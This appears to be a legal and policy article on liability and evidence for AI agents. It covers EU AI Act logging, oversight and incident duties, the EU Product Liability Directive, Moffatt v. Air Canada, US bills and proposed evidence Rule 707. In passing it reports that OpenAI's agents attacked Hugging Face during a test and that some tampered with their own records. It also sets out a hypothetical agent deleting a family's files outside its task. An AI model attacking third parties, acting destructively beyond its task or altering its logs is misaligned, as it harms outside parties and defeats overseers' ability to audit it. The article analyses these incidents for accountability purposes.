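| Rule | Purpose | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Logs, human oversight, monitoring and incident reports | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
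| EU AI Act, duties for the most powerful general-purpose models | Reports of serious incidents, among others | Apply now |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation without proof of carelessness | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | A reliability test for AI findings offered without an expert | Draft, under further study |
| US SAFE AI Act | Liability of developers for their models' unintended actions, among others | Discussion draft |
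| Singapore's framework for agents | Advice on responsibility and monitoring | Published in January 2026, voluntary |

### Which agents the AI Act covers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of how they are used. National Law Review lists uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Others are part of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

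These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

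The refund team is probably not high-risk, since compensating customers for late parcels is not among the listed uses. An agent that sorts the shop's job applications would be high-risk. It would still be high-risk if a person approved each decision, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarises in *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*.

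### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article does not require a full trace, so a log could show that the agent rejected an applicant without showing which documents it had read. Critics diagnose failures better when they can see an agent's inputs. The article also does not mention the saved states and model versions needed for a replay.

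*Article 26*, again in the European Commission's edition, requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months and to monitor the system according to its instructions for use. An AI critic could do much of this monitoring, because the article does not require a person to read every log.

If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the authorities and the provider (the Act's term for a developer that markets a system under its own name) and suspend use. The Act does not specify how many flags would amount to such a reason. In the earlier example only 29 per cent of flags were correct, so a single unchecked flag would be a weak reason to suspend a system, while forty flags that a person had confirmed would be a strong one. A deployer cannot tell how strong its reason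 is if it does not read its flags.

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. *Article 73*, on the European Commission's site, gives providers these deadlines, counted from when the provider or deployer learns of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
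| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

In most cases, the provider must report earlier if it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A critic that finds a probable cause within an hour could bring the report forward by two weeks. The provider must not wait until it has replayed the run and is certain, but it can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

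The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. Replaying the run on a copy should be safe, but testing a correction on the live agent could destroy evidence.

The July amendment did not postpone the start date of the chapter of the Act that contains Article 73. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, so providers have nothing to report under the article. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for incident reporting too.

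Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must already report serious incidents without undue delay. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This duty is the most relevant to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test and were not a high-risk system on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the Institute for Law & AI, warns that the duty has important limits and that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret it in light of its purpose.

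### Whether a critic counts as human oversight

An AI critic can support human oversight under the AI Act but cannot replace it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, requires that "natural persons", meaning humans, be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it.

The provider can help make this possible by building technical measures into the system, which could include a critic that points out anomalies. For some biometric identification systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and a critic could not replace either of them.

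The overseers must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article applies this to the high-risk system, but a reviewer can also rely too much on a critic. If a critic wrongly approves the system's rejection of a job application, the reviewer sees the same result from two machines and has even less reason to look closely.

Under Article 26, deployers must give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employee in the earlier example, who had 105 seconds to check each flag, would hardly have had that support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* adds that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. The privacy association would look for a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that triggers intervention, the route for escalating problems, and a record of what happened.

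Singapore's government recommends a similar division of work between people and software, but does not require it. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced what it calls the first comprehensive guide for organisations that deploy agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore Governance Framework for Agentic AI Launched* (2026) lists the guide's four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

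To avoid unclear responsibility, the framework recommends assigning it before the agents start work and setting checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. In the shop, a person could have to approve any refund above €40. On the technical side, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes organisations testing agents for accuracy and compliance with policy, introducing them gradually, monitoring them continuously and providing points at which a human takes over. A critic can be part of the testing and monitoring, but the shop would still have to name the person who receives the critic's alerts. The framework is voluntary, so ignoring it carries no penalty of its own, although a court elsewhere might consider such guidance when deciding what a careful company would have done.

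### Claims for defective software

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that its manufacturer was careless. The directive's explanatory recitals, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, show that it covers software of every risk level, including programs that customers use over the internet. Agents and critics are therefore both products. Member states must adopt the rules into national law by 9 December 2026. Products marketed before then generally remain under the 1985 rules.

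The directive would not cover the refund case. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, and only individuals can claim. Neither the shop's lost €30 nor an underpaid customer's missing €10 would qualify.

Suppose instead that a family buys an agent to tidy their computer files, and the agent permanently deletes ten years of photographs. The family must prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They can show that the photographs are gone, but the developer has the traces, the test results and the critic's flags.

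The directive's disclosure rules address this imbalance. If the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* points out that courts can order claimants to disclose evidence too, so the family might have to produce the instructions it gave the agent. The court can also require evidence in an easily understandable form. A developer that delivered several million tokens of raw trace might have to organise them. The family could then have another critic read the traces.

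Courts will presume that a product was defective in three situations, which Chambers' *Defective by Design* sets out. A critic's records could matter in each:

| The court presumes a defect if | In the family's case |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer does not disclose relevant evidence | The developer withholds its critic's flags after a court order |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | The agent lacks logging that the law requires |
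| An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage | The trace shows that the agent deleted folders outside its task |

The logging example comes from the directive's recitals. It will matter more once the AI Act's logging duty applies, but only for high-risk systems, and an agent that tidies photographs is probably not one.

The law also helps claimants who face excessive difficulty because a product is technically complex. They need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Even a modestly reliable diagnosis could help them do so, especially if a second critic reached it independently. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by replaying the run to show that the agent deletes the photographs only when the user tells it to.

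### What ignored alerts would prove

Suppose the developer's critic had flagged 40 unrequested deletions during testing, and nobody had read the flags. The flags would help the family show that the defect existed before the sale. The family would not need them to prove carelessness, because the directive does not require it.

They would also undermine one of the developer's defences. In many cases a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. If a check costing a few cents would have revealed the deletions, the defect was discoverable. For the kinds of harm that the directive covers, a developer therefore gains little by not running a critic.

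The developer might reply that most flags are false alarms. But at the 29 per cent precision of the earlier example, about 12 of the 40 flags would still be real, and 12 unrequested deletions are good evidence of a defect. The reply would be stronger in an ordinary negligence claim, where the issue is whether the developer behaved reasonably. A developer that had checked a random half of the flags and found nothing would be in a good position, while one that had checked none would have to explain why it paid for a critic and then ignored its flags.

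Records may be deleted before anyone asks for them. The directive gives people three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, with an overall limit that is normally ten years after the product went on sale. A deployer that deletes its logs after six months can comply with the AI Act and still be unable to show a court what its agent did. Keeping traces linked to complaints and confirmed failures for longer would be safer, as far as privacy law allows.

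### An airline's chatbot before a Canadian tribunal

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly indicated that he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. When Air Canada refused to pay, he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

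Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Sookman (2024) reports in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that the tribunal took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. Air Canada had to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

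The tribunal reached this result without a technical diagnosis. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that there was apparently no evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who designed it. The customer only had to show what the chatbot told him, that he reasonably relied on it, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An AI critic's account of the faulty step would have added little to his case, though Air Canada might have used one to recover the money from a supplier.

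The decision has limited value as a precedent because small-claims decisions of this kind do not bind courts. The phrase "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's reading of the airline's argument, which Air Canada had not explained. The case also concerned a customer who relied on false information, not an agent that took harmful actions by itself. Still, a company that blames its policy agent for a wrong refund would be making much the same argument to its customer.

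### American proposals on liability

The SAFE AI Act, a draft law in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) from the news outlet Transformer. Hugging Face was such a third party when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The proposal is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, so its wording may change.

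The law's final text would determine how useful a critic's finding is. If developers were liable no matter how careful they had been, a claimant would mainly need to show what the model did and what damage followed, which a good trace can establish. If liability depended on poor precautions, the claimant would also need evidence about the company's decisions.

The AI LEAD Act, another American bill, would treat AI systems more like ordinary products. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary lists defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty among the grounds for suing a developer. Under the bill, a developer could be sued for failure to warn if its critic had repeatedly found the same fault and the developer had told no customers.

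### An AI diagnosis without an expert

A claimant who has a critic's report must still get a court to consider it. In US federal courts, expert opinions have to pass the test in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering the opinion must show that it will probably help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. A party could try to avoid this test by submitting a machine's conclusion directly, with no expert to question.

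LexBlog's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) describes proposed Rule 707 as an attempt to close this loophole. Machine output would have to meet the same requirements as an expert's opinion. An official example is an AI report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The wording reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* exempts basic scientific instruments.

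The proposed rule is not in force and may never be. The advisory committee that drafts evidence rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A year later, the committee decided not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026.

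The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, arguing that the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Other critics fear that the rule would encourage parties to submit AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the law professor Andrea Roth, who answers that courts can already admit such evidence. If Roth is right, courts could still admit it if the rule were dropped.

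Suppose the developer of the refund agents offered a critic's report that the shop's expired file caused the overpayment. Under the draft, a judge would have to consider four matters:

1. Whether the report helps with a disputed fact. It could help to establish which policy the agent opened, but not whose job it was to delete the old one.
2. Whether the critic had sufficient data. If the log left out the folder listing, the critic could not know what the agent had to choose from.
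3. Whether the method is reliable. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, critics named the wrong step in most long runs, so a bare diagnosis is weak evidence. A successful replay would make the diagnosis much stronger.
4. Whether the critic applied the method properly here. Error rates measured with one set of instructions may not hold for another.

The draft would matter less for simple searches. Listing every refund above €40 involves no expert judgement, and the other side can check the list against the bank's records.

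American courts treat authentication, which means showing that an item is what a party claims it is, as separate from reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines this distinction. Proof that nobody edited the critic's report after the critic wrote it does not show that the critic was right.

### Five questions to ask of an AI finding

Whatever the forum, the weight of a critic's finding depends on how its user can answer five questions.

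*Is the trace complete and unaltered?* Software that the agent cannot control should write the log, since some of OpenAI's agents tampered with their own records. The operator can also compute a digital fingerprint of each trace when the run ends and deposit the fingerprint with an outside party. If anyone later edits the trace, it will no longer match that fingerprint. This check cannot detect entries that the software never recorded, so the log should also be compared with independent records. For example, if the payment company lists 412 refunds and the traces contain 400, twelve are missing from the traces.

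*Are the critic's error rates known for this kind of case?* A recall of 98 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on software tasks may not hold for refunds. The other evidence matters as well. If a bank statement and a complaint already make it equally likely that a run was faulty or sound, a flag with those error rates raises the probability of a fault to

$$\frac{0.98}{0.98+0.05} = 0.95$$

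whereas the same flag on a randomly chosen run, at a base rate of 2 per cent, means a probability of only 29 per cent. If the false-alarm rate on refunds were really 30 per cent, the first figure would fall from 95 to 77 per cent. The calculation assumes that the critic did not base its flag on the complaint, which would count the same evidence twice.

*Did anyone replay the diagnosis, with a control?* Suppose that the corrected run succeeds in all five continuations and the original action fails in all five. If the correction made no difference, the five successes would all fall on its side only once in 252 arrangements:

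$$\frac{1}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{1}{252}$$

With three successes against none, the figure is one in 12, which is much weaker evidence. Both calculations depend on restoring the original state faithfully. The person presenting the result should also disclose any corrections that failed, because someone who tries twelve useless corrections has a good chance of seeing a three-to-none result.

*Who chose the critic?* An operator could run several and present only the one that clears it. If each of five critics misses a given fault 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least one will miss it with a probability of

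$$1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$$

Shared errors would reduce this figure, but it would still exceed 20 per cent unless all five always made the same mistakes. The operator should therefore disclose every critic it ran, along with its instructions, thresholds and results. A critic that both sides agreed on before seeing its verdict deserves more weight.

To repeat the analysis, the other side needs the trace, the critic's exact instructions and access to the same model version. One repetition is not enough, because a critic may name a different step when it reads the same run again. If the critic names step 2 in nine of ten repetitions, it is consistent, but it could be consistently wrong. The other side should therefore also be free to use a different model. If the trace is too confidential to share, a court could appoint a neutral expert to run the analysis with both models. If the operator has deleted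 the trace, nobody can check the finding against what the agent did.
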